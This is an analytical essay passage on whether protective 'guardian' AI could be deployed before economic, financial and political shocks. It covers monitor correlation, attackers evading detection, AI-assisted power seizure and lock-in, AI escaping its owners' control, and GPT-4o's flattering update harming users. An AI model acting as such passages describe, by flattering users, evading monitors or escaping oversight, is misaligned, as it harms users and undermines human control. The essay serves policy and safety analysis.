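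The chance to solve a problem can also disappear because people learn too much. Once a country has won the race to superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to share the benefits. But before anyone knows who will win, the United States and China could each promise to share them and respect the other's sovereignty if it wins. MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that both have reason to agree, because a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources is worth more than a 20 per cent chance of all of them. They called this uncertainty a veil of ignorance, a phrase from political philosophy for choosing rules without knowing one's own place under them.

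The average share is the same in both cases, so the argument works only if each extra share is worth less than the one before. Suppose a country values a share *s* of the world at √*s*. A guaranteed fifth is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a one-in-five chance of everything is worth only 0.2 × √1 = 0.2. A country that valued every extra share equally would have no preference, and a leader who wanted domination for its own sake might prefer the gamble.

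Confidence also affects whether rivals can reach a deal. On the same formula, a country that puts its chance of winning at *p* will accept any guaranteed share above *p*². If both rivals think they have a 60 per cent chance, each will accept a little over 36 per cent, which leaves plenty to bargain over. If both think they have an 80 per cent chance, each wants more than 64 per cent, and no division can satisfy them. A deal can therefore become impossible before anyone has won, once both sides are confident enough of winning. An agreement would also have to bind the winner after it had gained overwhelming power. MacAskill and Moorhouse accepted that making such promises credible is very hard, and hoped that AI could help.

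It also matters whether somebody can later restore what the harm destroyed. If so, a problem may be able to wait even if it comes first. Economic harm looks like the best candidate, because money can replace much of what people lose.

### Lost jobs

A superintelligence could do a lot for an economy that was losing jobs by forecasting which occupations would shrink next, comparing thousands of tax and benefit schemes, and inventing products that made the country richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected a century's worth of technological progress to more than double average incomes eventually, and thought abundant AI and robot labour could raise them much further. They did not assume that everyone would benefit. If wages made up a shrinking share of income, most of the rest would go to the owners of capital and land unless governments redistributed it.

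Redistribution requires taxes, transfers and laws, which only governments can impose. Suppose a worker loses a job that paid $3,000 a month, all of which went on bills, and has savings to last four months. On the day she is dismissed, a superintelligence designs an excellent income-support scheme. The legislature needs ten months to pass it, and the benefits agency needs eight more to start paying. By then she has gone 14 months without money for her bills. The government can send her the missing $42,000, but she may already have lost her home and moved her children to another school. An ordinary unemployment benefit that began automatically, with no AI involved, would have helped her in the fifth month, when her savings had run out.

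The details of the scheme can wait, but the power to pay benefits quickly cannot. A government could pass a law now that raises benefits automatically once unemployment rises past a set rate, and let a later AI improve the scheme. Agreement would probably also be easier to reach now, while few people know whether they will lose their jobs. After the losses, the workers who kept their jobs and the firms that profited would know what the scheme would cost them.

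The evidence from 2026 suggests there is still time to do this. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October, global call centre employment was 5.3 per cent below its peak of December 2023. Headcount had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without such a fall, and the latest drop was the steepest. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. The timing alone would be weak evidence about the cause, but Revelio Labs also compared occupations in middle-income countries. Before ChatGPT, call centre jobs there grew in step with other office and administrative jobs. Since then, they have stalled or declined while other white-collar work has kept growing.

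Other reports suggest otherwise. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) described a Philippine outsourcing industry that was still expanding and had employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* quoted the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who believed AI was fuelling the industry's growth. Both sets of reports may be accurate, since companies could be cutting call centre staff at home while sending some of the remaining work abroad, and the Philippine total includes information technology and other business services. But together they make it hard to argue that AI is already wiping out the occupation.

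A fall of about 2 per cent a year is too gradual to be a shock, but some of the harm would still be hard for a later AI to repair. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8 per cent of the former call centre workers who moved to other jobs in middle-income countries reached the better-paid technical and customer roles. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. It also cited International Labour Organization research showing that the jobs most exposed to automation in poorer countries are often the entry-level office posts through which women and young people get into steady work. A superintelligence might make a country rich enough to support a woman who never got that start, but it could not give her the ten years of work experience she missed.

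### Falling markets

A sell-off in companies tied to AI data centres cut the S&P 500 index of large American companies by 4.4 per cent on 5 November 2026, according to AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). The Nasdaq, which contains more technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent and ended the day 11.9 per cent below its October record. Investors were worried about borrowing costs and the chance that governments would pause construction of data centres after the Democrats' victories in that week's elections.

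No AI had misbehaved, so a guardian watching for rogue agents would have found nothing to stop. A later AI might give better warning of such a fall, although a trusted forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If investors believed that shares would crash next month, they would sell today. Once a panic starts, central banks can lend to solvent firms and governments can guarantee deposits, and they have the legal authority to act within days. A superintelligence could advise them on how much to lend and to whom, but it would add less than in a slow crisis because these institutions already act fast.

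A deep or lasting slump would threaten the guardian itself. In Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks* (2026), analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30 per cent of the data centre capacity that the United States was expected to add in 2028. The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI, rose to a record. The builders of a guardian would need the same chips, buildings and loans as the rest of the industry. A crash could therefore delay the guardian when people were counting on it, though it would delay new dangers too.

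### AI agents in finance

Financial firms are beginning to let AI agents move money and place trades, and these agents could do damage within seconds. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work in the Federal Reserve system but wrote in a personal capacity, modelled the risks in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They adapted a formula that banks use for loans, in which the expected loss is the probability of default times the fraction of the debt the bank would lose times the amount outstanding. For an agent, they replaced these terms with the probability of a harmful action, its severity and how far the damage can spread.

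The danger grows when many firms rely on the same AI model. If 40 banks run payment agents on 40 unrelated models, a faulty update hurts one bank, and the other 39 can absorb the loss. But if all 40 use the same model, the fault hits every bank at once, and adding another bank that uses the model doesn't spread the loss.

Guardian AIs have the same weakness. Suppose *N* monitors each make errors with variance σ², and any two monitors' errors have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is then σ²((1 − *r*)/*N* + *r*). If *r* is 0.3, ten monitors reduce the variance to 37 per cent of a single monitor's. A hundred reduce it only to about 31 per cent, and no number of monitors can reduce it below 30 per cent. A firm that wants better protection should buy monitors built on different models.

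Nagaraj and Lee also asked what a clever attacker would do about better monitoring. In their model, the attacker has a fixed amount of effort to divide between attacks that defenders can detect and reverse, and attacks that they can neither detect nor reverse. Spending on detection makes the first sort less rewarding, so the attacker shifts effort to the second. With the numbers they chose for illustration, their formula gives these results, in arbitrary units:

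| Spending on detection | Share of effort going to irreversible attacks | Irreversible harm | Reversible harm | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 0.15 | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 54% | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.40 | less than 0.01 | 0.40 |

On these numbers, detection cuts total harm by more than 60 per cent, but irreversible harm nearly triples, and a later AI could not repair that harm.

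Nagaraj and Lee concluded that defensive AI reduces the catastrophic part of the risk only through prevention, such as withholding a password from an agent or setting a hard limit on the size of its trades. In their model, prevention both removes opportunities for attack and leaves attackers with less to gain, so they try less. The rate of catastrophes is proportional to (1 − *c*)², where *c* runs from 0 for no prevention to 1 for complete prevention, so raising *c* from 0 to 0.5 cuts the rate by three quarters.

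Much of this follows from Nagaraj and Lee's assumption that nobody can intercept the irreversible action. It happens instantly, so a monitor that reacts to it is always too late. That is realistic for a leaked secret or a payment that settles immediately, but less so if a bank can hold every large transfer for an hour while a guardian checks it. A guardrail like Bengio's Scientist AI, which judges an action before it takes effect, could then prevent the harm, provided that it judged correctly. The assumption that the attacker's effort is fixed is also questionable, since a criminal who gave up when detection improved would do less harm of both kinds. Nagaraj and Lee made clear that they had not fitted their numbers to real banks, so the model can't be used to estimate the size of the danger. It does give a good reason to put the guardian before the irreversible step.

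It also gives a reason not to leave prevention to the banks. Each bank in the model protects itself against failures that would come back to hurt it, but ignores the damage it would pass on to others. Talks between the banks would not help, because each is already making its best choice whatever the others do. A regulator has to require more prevention, especially from the most connected firms, or cut some of the connections. A later AI might calculate the requirement more accurately, but the regulator has to impose one before the failure.

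### A seizure of power

A later AI would have far fewer means of countering political harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought that people seeking power could use AI of only intermediate ability to take complete control of a country or an AI company. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order or change sides. An automated army and civil service that obeyed one person would remove that check. The plotters might be foreign hackers, employees who had planted hidden instructions in the machines, or leaders already in office.

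Suppose a president does this with systems that can watch a population and fly armed drones, but cannot outthink the best human strategists. Two years later the country's laboratories, which now answer to the president, produce an aligned superintelligence. It serves the people who had it built, and they do not want elections back. The citizens who hoped it would restore their rights have no way to use it. Its alignment leaves them worse off, because a less obedient system might have refused some of its orders.

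MacAskill and Moorhouse expected the danger of people seizing power with an AI's help to come earlier than the danger of an AI seizing power by itself, because an AI has an easier task when it is helping willing people who already hold some power.

People who seize power this way may also be able to keep it. *Lock-in* is a state of affairs that its holders can maintain for a very long time. Past dictatorships have often ended when the ruler died or his supporters lost faith in him. AI could make a regime more likely to survive both. The regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep renewing its workforce from that copy, so that loyalty never faded between generations. It could use surveillance and lie detection to find opponents before they organised. Rulers might even bind themselves to treaties that machines would keep enforcing after every party regretted them.

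Lock-in can last too long for repair to help people alive today, even if it isn't permanent. A regime with a one in 50 chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting about 34 years. If AI cut that yearly chance to one in 5,000, the figure would be nearly 3,500 years. Any repair would then almost certainly come after everyone now alive had died.

An early economic lead can become hard to reverse in a similar way. MacAskill and Moorhouse gave a toy example in which growth keeps accelerating, so that the size of an economy at time *t* is *e* to the power *t*². If a country is one unit of time ahead of a rival at time *t*, its economy is *e* to the power 2*t* + 1 times as large. That is about 20 times at *t* = 1 and nearly 150 times at *t* = 2, although both countries are following the same path. Real economies may never grow like this, but if they did, the leader would have little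 to fear from a rival that acquired a superintelligence slightly later.

The argument still allows for a seizure of power to be prevented or undone. If power were seized in one country, other countries would still have their own AI, which they could use to help the opposition or deter the new ruler from going further. An AI that is loyal today may behave differently in a situation nobody trained it for. The surveillance that protects a dictator could also have exposed the plot beforehand. Most of these possibilities depend on somebody outside the plot still having capable AI and the freedom to use it. If the seizure were worldwide, or the leading country were far enough ahead, there might be nobody left in that position.

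The useful work therefore has to be done early. MacAskill and Moorhouse wanted developers to decide in advance what an AI should do if a president gave it an order that might be unconstitutional. An AI that would refuse to help with a coup protects people only if it is already running the drones when the order comes. MacAskill and Moorhouse also noted that almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to take over the government. That agreement will be harder to turn into law once particular people can see that they might gain from a takeover.

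### Gawdat's fifteen bad years

Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, shares many of these fears but still expects a later AI to save people. In the interview *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (The Diary of a CEO, 2025), he predicted 12 to 15 years of dystopia, with growing signs in 2026 and a clear slide in 2027, followed by a utopia run by AI. He blamed the dystopia on people, especially leaders who would use AI to fight wars and control their populations. He expected most jobs to disappear. Governments might then pay everyone a basic income, but he feared that the machines' owners would come to see the recipients as a cost and pay them less and less.

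Gawdat thought competition would end the bad years. If China hands its weapons over to AI, he argued, America must do the same or lose, and leaders everywhere will give up one decision after another until AI is in charge. He called this the "second dilemma". He expected the AI to be kind because of what he called the minimum energy principle. Intelligence brings order to chaos, he argued, and the more intelligent a being is, the less it wastes. Killing a million people wastes energy, money and lives, so he concluded that a superintelligent AI would not want to do it.

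The part about competition is plausible, since commanders who wait for human approval may well lose to those who do not. But rulers can delegate decisions without giving up power. They can let an AI run every battle and still choose the enemy, just as a company's owner can leave the business to managers and keep the right to dismiss them. Gawdat's bad years would also give rulers more than a decade to make their position permanent. He treated the handover as nearly inevitable and did not explain why lock-in would not come first.

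Gawdat's reason for expecting kindness is weaker. Efficiency is about how to reach a goal, and it gives no reason to prefer one goal to another. An AI told to keep one family in power forever could do so efficiently. The interviewer, Steven Bartlett, raised a similar objection, asking whether an efficient AI would want people to have children or use health services. Gawdat replied that nature thrives by creating more life, since the way to have more tigers is to have more deer. But most species that ever lived have died out, so nature is a poor model for a guardian.

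Gawdat considered rulers who gave the AI a monstrous order, such as reducing the world's population from 7 billion to 1 billion. He thought the AI would eventually decide that this was the wrong objective. It would then no longer be pursuing the aims of the people directing it, so his rescue needs a superintelligence that escapes its owners' control and turns out to be benevolent. That would break a lock-in, but it would also mean that attempts to align the AI had failed and that the failure had turned out well by luck.

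Even if Gawdat is right about the ending, a worker who loses her job at 50 would be at least 62 when the good years began, and the people killed in the wars he predicts would not live to see them. His example of job losses is an invented call centre firm that cuts its staff from 2,000 to 1,800, or 10 per cent. Revelio Labs measured a worldwide fall of about half that, which looks more like a gradual decline than a collapse. But he does not expect a clear slide until 2027, so it is too early to check his dates.

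He said he hoped he was wrong, and he did not advise anyone to wait. He urged governments to prepare for job losses before they happened, and calculated that 10 to 12 per cent of the world's military spending could end extreme poverty. Existing governments could act on both with existing money.

### The replacement of GPT-4o

A later AI has already replaced a harmful earlier one on a small scale. GPT-4o was the standard model in ChatGPT for more than a year, but OpenAI withdrew it in favour of newer models after reports that it had harmed some users. The conditions were about as favourable as they could be, since OpenAI controlled the service, had a better model ready and needed no new law.

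The trouble became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update on the 25th that made GPT-4o flatter people and encourage their doubts and anger. Three days later the company began to withdraw the update. The quickest remedy was to restore an older AI, the previous version of the model. On 7 August OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but after many users objected, it restored the old model for paying customers within days. Later that month the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had taken his own life sued the company, alleging that his conversations with ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after its first attempt. It said that only about 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing the model each day by then.

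The newer models were measurably safer. In October 2025 OpenAI published tests of an updated GPT-5 on conversations chosen for their difficulty. Clinicians found that it gave 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in conversations about suicide or self-harm, and 39 per cent fewer when the user showed signs of psychosis or mania. These were the company's own tests, and the clinicians agreed with one another only about three quarters of the time, but differences that large probably reflect a real improvement. The original GPT-5 had also needed correcting. On an automated test of conversations about suicide, it met OpenAI's standard 77 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the update two months later.

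People who liked GPT-4o caused most of the delay in withdrawing it. Some had grown attached to it and felt its removal as a loss, so replacing it did them a little harm. The newer models may have made an important difference for users who reached a crisis after the change. They could not help those who had already died, and any compensation for the families will have to come from OpenAI, through settlements or the courts.

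## Estimating whether the guardian would arrive before the shock

OpenAI took six months to finish replacing GPT-4o, although it ran the service itself and had a safer model ready from the start. A guardian meant for other people's systems would probably take longer to deploy. So even if a firm or government knew when somebody would invent a guardian, it would not know how long it had to manage without one.

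### Four stages of arrival

A guardian has to pass through four stages before it protects anyone:

1. A laboratory has an AI that is capable of the job.
2. Testers check that it works and does no serious harm of its own.
3. Somebody with the authority to do so approves its use.
4. Engineers put it in place wherever the harm could occur.

The *deployment lag* is the time between a guardian becoming technically possible and its protection being in place, including checking, approval and installation. Suppose a laboratory trains an AI that can detect an intruder in an electricity grid's computers and cut them off within a second. Grid companies will not connect it until testers have shown that it rarely cuts off a legitimate operator. The regulator may have to change a rule that only a person can disconnect equipment. Then hundreds of companies with different equipment have to install it. If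 checking takes six months, approval another six and installation a year, the lag is two years. It would be shorter if the regulator drafted the new rule while the testers were still working.

Checking what an AI can do may be getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) work at METR, which tests advanced AI for dangerous abilities. In November they reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities AI needs for AI research were becoming harder to measure as well as improving. If a model passes every task testers have, they can't tell where its limits are, and anyone relying on a guardian needs to know its limits.

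Slow installation can also make things worse for the people still waiting. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, studied repairs to the Firefox web browser that its developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The published repairs showed attackers where to find the flaws, and GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each.

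### A simple model of the race

A simple model shows how much the lag matters. Its numbers are invented. Let the guardian's capability appear at an average rate of *g* per year and the shock at an average rate of *s* per year, independently of each other, and let the deployment lag be *d* years. If the capability appears at time *t*, the guardian is in place at *t* + *d*, and it comes first only if no shock has happened by then. The chance of that is *e* to the power −*s*(*t* + *d*). Averaging over every possible *t* gives

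chance that protection comes first = *g*/(*g* + *s*) × *e*^(−*sd*)

The fraction is the chance that the capability appears before the shock. The other term is the chance that no shock then happens during the lag.

Suppose the capability takes four years to arrive on average and the shock takes three, so that *g* is 1/4 and *s* is 1/3. With no lag, protection comes first 43 per cent of the time. A two-year lag cuts this to 22 per cent.

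| Case | Mean wait for capability | Mean wait for shock | Lag | Protection comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lag | 4 years | 3 years | 0 | 43% |
| Two-year lag | 4 years | 3 years | 2 years | 22% |
| Capability comes sooner | 2 years | 3 years | 2 years | 31% |
| Lag is shorter | 4 years | 3 years | 1 year | 31% |
| Shock comes later | 4 years | 6 years | 2 years | 43% |
| Capability and shock both come sooner | 2 years | 1.5 years | 2 years | 11% |
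| Capability and shock both come later | 8 years | 6 years | 2 years | 31% |

In this example, taking one year off the lag helps as much as taking two years off the wait for the capability. Even if a laboratory had the capability today, a two-year lag would leave only a 51 per cent chance of being in time. If AI progress doubled in speed but checking, approval and installation took as long as before, the guardian and the shock would both come sooner, and the chance of being in time would fall by half. Whether faster AI progress is reassuring therefore depends on whether the lag shrinks as well.

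The model assumes that a shock is no more likely next month than it was a year ago, but the danger probably grows as AI improves. It also assumes that a shock is certain to come eventually. If the chance of one ever coming were only 50 per cent, the chance of an unprotected shock in the two-year case would be half of 78 per cent, or 39 per cent. The most doubtful assumption is that the capability and the shock arrive independently.

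### When one advance brings both threat and remedy

The same AI progress often produces both the threat and the remedy. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help an engineer repair them or a criminal exploit them, and one that is good at virology can help develop vaccines or weapons. The date of the advance matters much less in such cases because it makes both uses possible at once. The guardian arrives in time only if the deployment lag is shorter than the *adaptation buffer*, the time between a dangerous capability first appearing at a leading laboratory and its becoming widely available.

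The policy researcher Helen Toner introduced the idea of a buffer in her essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She noted that each new best model costs more to train than the last, but once somebody has reached a given level of ability, reaching it again quickly becomes cheaper. She compared this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. Governments can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but they can't prevent it forever without extremely intrusive controls. The delay is still valuable because, during this buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

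The protective capability may appear before or after the dangerous one. If it appears *k* months after, the deployment lag is *d* months and the buffer is *B* months, the guardian arrives in time when *k* + *d* is less than *B*. If developers build the protection first, *k* is negative.

The easiest way to estimate the buffer is to measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones. Most estimates of the gap in general ability are short. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average gap of four months since January, using an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days open-weight models took to reach scores the closed ones had already achieved. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days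 behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A forum post, *How far behind are open models*, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are private. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

For computer attacks, the buffer seems to be about half a year. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) bases its estimate on the best open-weight model in October. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a later trial in which models tried to break into three simulated networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released for download in November, did about as well as a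 closed model that Anthropic had produced in June.

On these figures, the grid guardian with its two-year lag would be more than a year late. Checking alone could use up most of the buffer. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. They published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. Checking a guardian would involve much of the same work, although the reviewers were assessing a danger.

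The real buffer could be longer or shorter than the gap between models. Laboratories have their best models for some time before releasing them, and could give defenders early access. Criminals need time to learn how to use a new model, and many can't afford the hardware for the largest ones. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* research includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the best AI within a year. An attacker who steals a closed model, or tricks it into helping, also doesn't have to wait for an open one. The gap may also shrink as progress speeds up. If open-weight developers stayed equally far behind in ability while the leaders improved twice as fast, a four-month gap would shrink to two months.

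Protection also spreads gradually. Suppose the buffer is five months, checking and approval take two, and half of the remaining unprotected firms install the guardian every three months after that. Half of the firms would then be protected when the dangerous capability becomes widely available. Whether that averts a shock depends on which firms are still unprotected, and it may not if they include the largest banks.

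None of these estimates applies to people who already control a leading laboratory, or to an AI that escapes from one. They do not have to wait for the capability to spread, so there is no buffer against them. Toner said she was writing about misuse, and was much less hopeful that people could adapt to machines more capable than themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse feared that a government with first access to the best AI might seize power. That could happen before anyone outside had the means to respond, so only a guardian already in place could help.

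### Gradual progress or a sudden lead

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects AI to progress gradually enough for people to get a lot of help from it before any AI can cause a catastrophe. Before any system can overpower humanity, there should be a slightly less capable one, and weaker ones before that. Companies would use these earlier systems because they would be worth a great deal of money, and people could use some of them for monitoring, computer security and alignment research. A dangerous new system would then arrive in a world already full of AIs nearly as capable. In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano made this idea measurable by predicting that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

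If he is right, people would acquire the guardian in stages, each good enough to deal with the dangers that exist when it arrives, so nobody would have to build one great guardian in time.

Yudkowsky has long expected something closer to the opposite, an intelligence explosion in which a small lead could quickly become a large one. Suppose one laboratory is four months ahead of its rivals and AI research is going at ten times its usual speed. Its lead would then be worth more than three years of ordinary progress. The rivals' systems might still guard against last year's dangers but could be useless against the leader's system.

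A guardian normally has an advantage because it is newer than the systems it opposes. Toner had heard people argue that defenders could always use the latest model against attackers who had only the previous one. She thought this would work to some extent in some cases. It doesn't work at all when the newest system is the danger. The two views differ mainly over how far the most dangerous system would exceed the best one still on people's side in ability.

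Christiano's argument also depends on people using the helpful systems they have. Suppose AI improves steadily, but each new protective tool takes two years to check, approve and install. People would then always be using two-year-old tools against new dangerous systems. That delay is already a serious handicap at today's pace, and it gets worse if progress speeds up.

### Evidence from inside a leading company

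The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October. The team reviewed internal test results, including those of unreleased models, along with data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

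The doubling is uncertain. The figure ranged from 1.1, which would hardly be an acceleration, to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the tests. Including models from other laboratories lowered it to 1.4. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and progress on these may not carry over to messier work. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

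Several forecasters still changed their minds because of it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's help alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Less than three months earlier, the chance of reaching that level by November had been below 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model. Unless developers deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. They put the chance of AI that can automate all office work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

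Their methods gave slightly different dates. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line gave a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, while extending employees' own reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Their record is another reason for some caution. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Measurable progress had been very fast, but only about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent.

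Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company had told investors it might soon meet. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

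The main uncertainty is whether AI's help in building better AI compounds, since a shortage of chips or new ideas could stop it. There is some evidence against a runaway acceleration soon. *Lines of Defense for Transformative AI* (The Fae Initiative, 2026) cites a study in which the best agents still struggled with open-ended AI research, and an economic model in which the feedback loop of AI improving AI was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

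So far, the facts fit Christiano's picture better than Yudkowsky's. A doubling in the pace of research is large, but it is not a leap to superintelligence, and open-weight models still catch up within months. AI is already helping with security and monitoring. But the economic growth Christiano predicted has barely begun. The world economy would have to grow by about 19 per cent a year to double in four years, and AI has not yet had any large effect on growth. If superhuman AI researchers do arrive in 2027, very dangerous systems could follow before most firms and governments have put the earlier, helpful ones to use.

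### How far to trust the forecasts

Other experts expect a much longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May. The institute asked about AI that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The typical expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such an AI existed before 2100. Assuming it did happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with the middle half of their probability falling between 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

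These dates assume that it happens at all, which matters for anyone planning around them. If there is an 80 per cent chance that it ever happens, and half of that chance falls by 2050, the chance of it happening by 2050 is roughly 40 per cent.

Recent forecasts by the same kinds of people have mostly been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most, but in August 2025 he predicted that AI would score only 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher thought AI would not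 solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. By October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important open problems.

Forecasters did much better on the economy. Most had expected no large effects on growth or employment by now, and Todd found that they were right. AI's abilities have grown faster than people expected, but firms have not changed the economy nearly as quickly. That slowness gives workers more time before a shock, but it also suggests that firms would be slow to install a guardian.

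Moving every date earlier by the same amount would be a mistake. Todd mostly scored forecasts of test results over a year or two, and a test can be much easier to pass than a whole occupation is to master. The survey also finished six months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, so some of the panel might answer differently now. But recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress, so a planner should take early dates more seriously than the survey's medians suggest.

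The deployment lag matters more under the forecasts of faster progress. Suppose the capability and the shock each have a mean wait of 24 years, in line with the experts' median date, and the lag is two years. On the simple model, protection comes first 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent without a lag. If each has a mean wait of one year, with the same lag, the figure falls to 7 per cent. People can therefore reasonably leave approval and installation for later if they expect slow progress, but not if they expect superhuman researchers in 2027.

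### Building protection early

In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Forethought, 2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that people should develop protective uses of AI sooner instead of waiting for general progress to supply them. They discuss tools that help people foresee problems, such as automated forecasting, tools that help rivals reach and verify agreements, and tools aimed at particular dangers. For example, screening systems could stop someone from ordering the DNA for a new pandemic virus, and automated research might help alignment keep up with AI's growing abilities.

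They didn't expect to bring any of these forward by decades, because companies will build whatever is profitable soon after it becomes possible. The gain might be only weeks or months for popular products, but years for a tool with few paying customers, such as one that checks whether governments are obeying a treaty.

A few months can determine whether the guardian arrives in time. Suppose a dangerous ability will spread six months after it first appears, the matching protection will become possible three months after the ability appears, and deployment takes four months. The guardian is then in place after seven months, one month too late. If its developers bring the protection forward by two months, the guardian is in place a month before the ability spreads.

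Developers can prepare for an ability that AI does not have yet. They can collect examples of the task so that they can train a new model on them at once, write tests that show whether it does the task well, and build the software that connects it to other tools. Much of this will go out of date, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought it could still be worth doing if it helped during a critical period. They also wanted laboratories to promise computing power to protective work. As AI takes over more research, the people who choose what it works on will have more influence over which abilities come first.

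Speeding up protective technology is also easier than slowing down dangerous technology. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) points out that one group can build a useful tool without anyone's permission. But if one group declines to build a dangerous tool, another can build it instead. Attempts to slow a technology also turn the people working on it into opponents, while almost everyone can support a better screening system.

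Protective AI may also speed up AI in general, bringing the danger closer. They accepted that this was a real drawback of some projects, since automating alignment research could easily help other AI research too, but they thought a negotiation tool would have little effect on the overall pace. A developer has to weigh the benefit of getting a tool sooner against the harm of getting all AI sooner, and the answer will differ between tools. They also noted that coordination tools could help a small group take power, or commit people to choices they later regret.

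### Slowing the danger and shortening approval

Toner favoured briefly delaying the spread of dangerous abilities, but not trying to prevent it for ever. Laboratories can keep their strongest models private and give defenders access first. Anthropic tried this with Project Glasswing, an effort to use an advanced model to repair software before attackers had anything similar. Better forecasting also helps, because defenders can start work when they see an ability coming. When Toner wrote, OpenAI had already reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. She took this as a sign that the buffer for that danger had begun and that work on defences should start at once.

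A pause on all advanced AI would also delay the guardian's capability, but it can still help. In the simple model, doubling the wait for both the capability and the shock raised the chance of being in time from 22 to 31 per cent, because checking, approval and installation still took two years. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowing, followed by an international agreement. They argued that companies were not on course to align a superhuman AI researcher, and feared that China could probably steal the method of training one and perhaps the model itself. A pause would mostly postpone the problem unless people used it to improve alignment or prepare defences.

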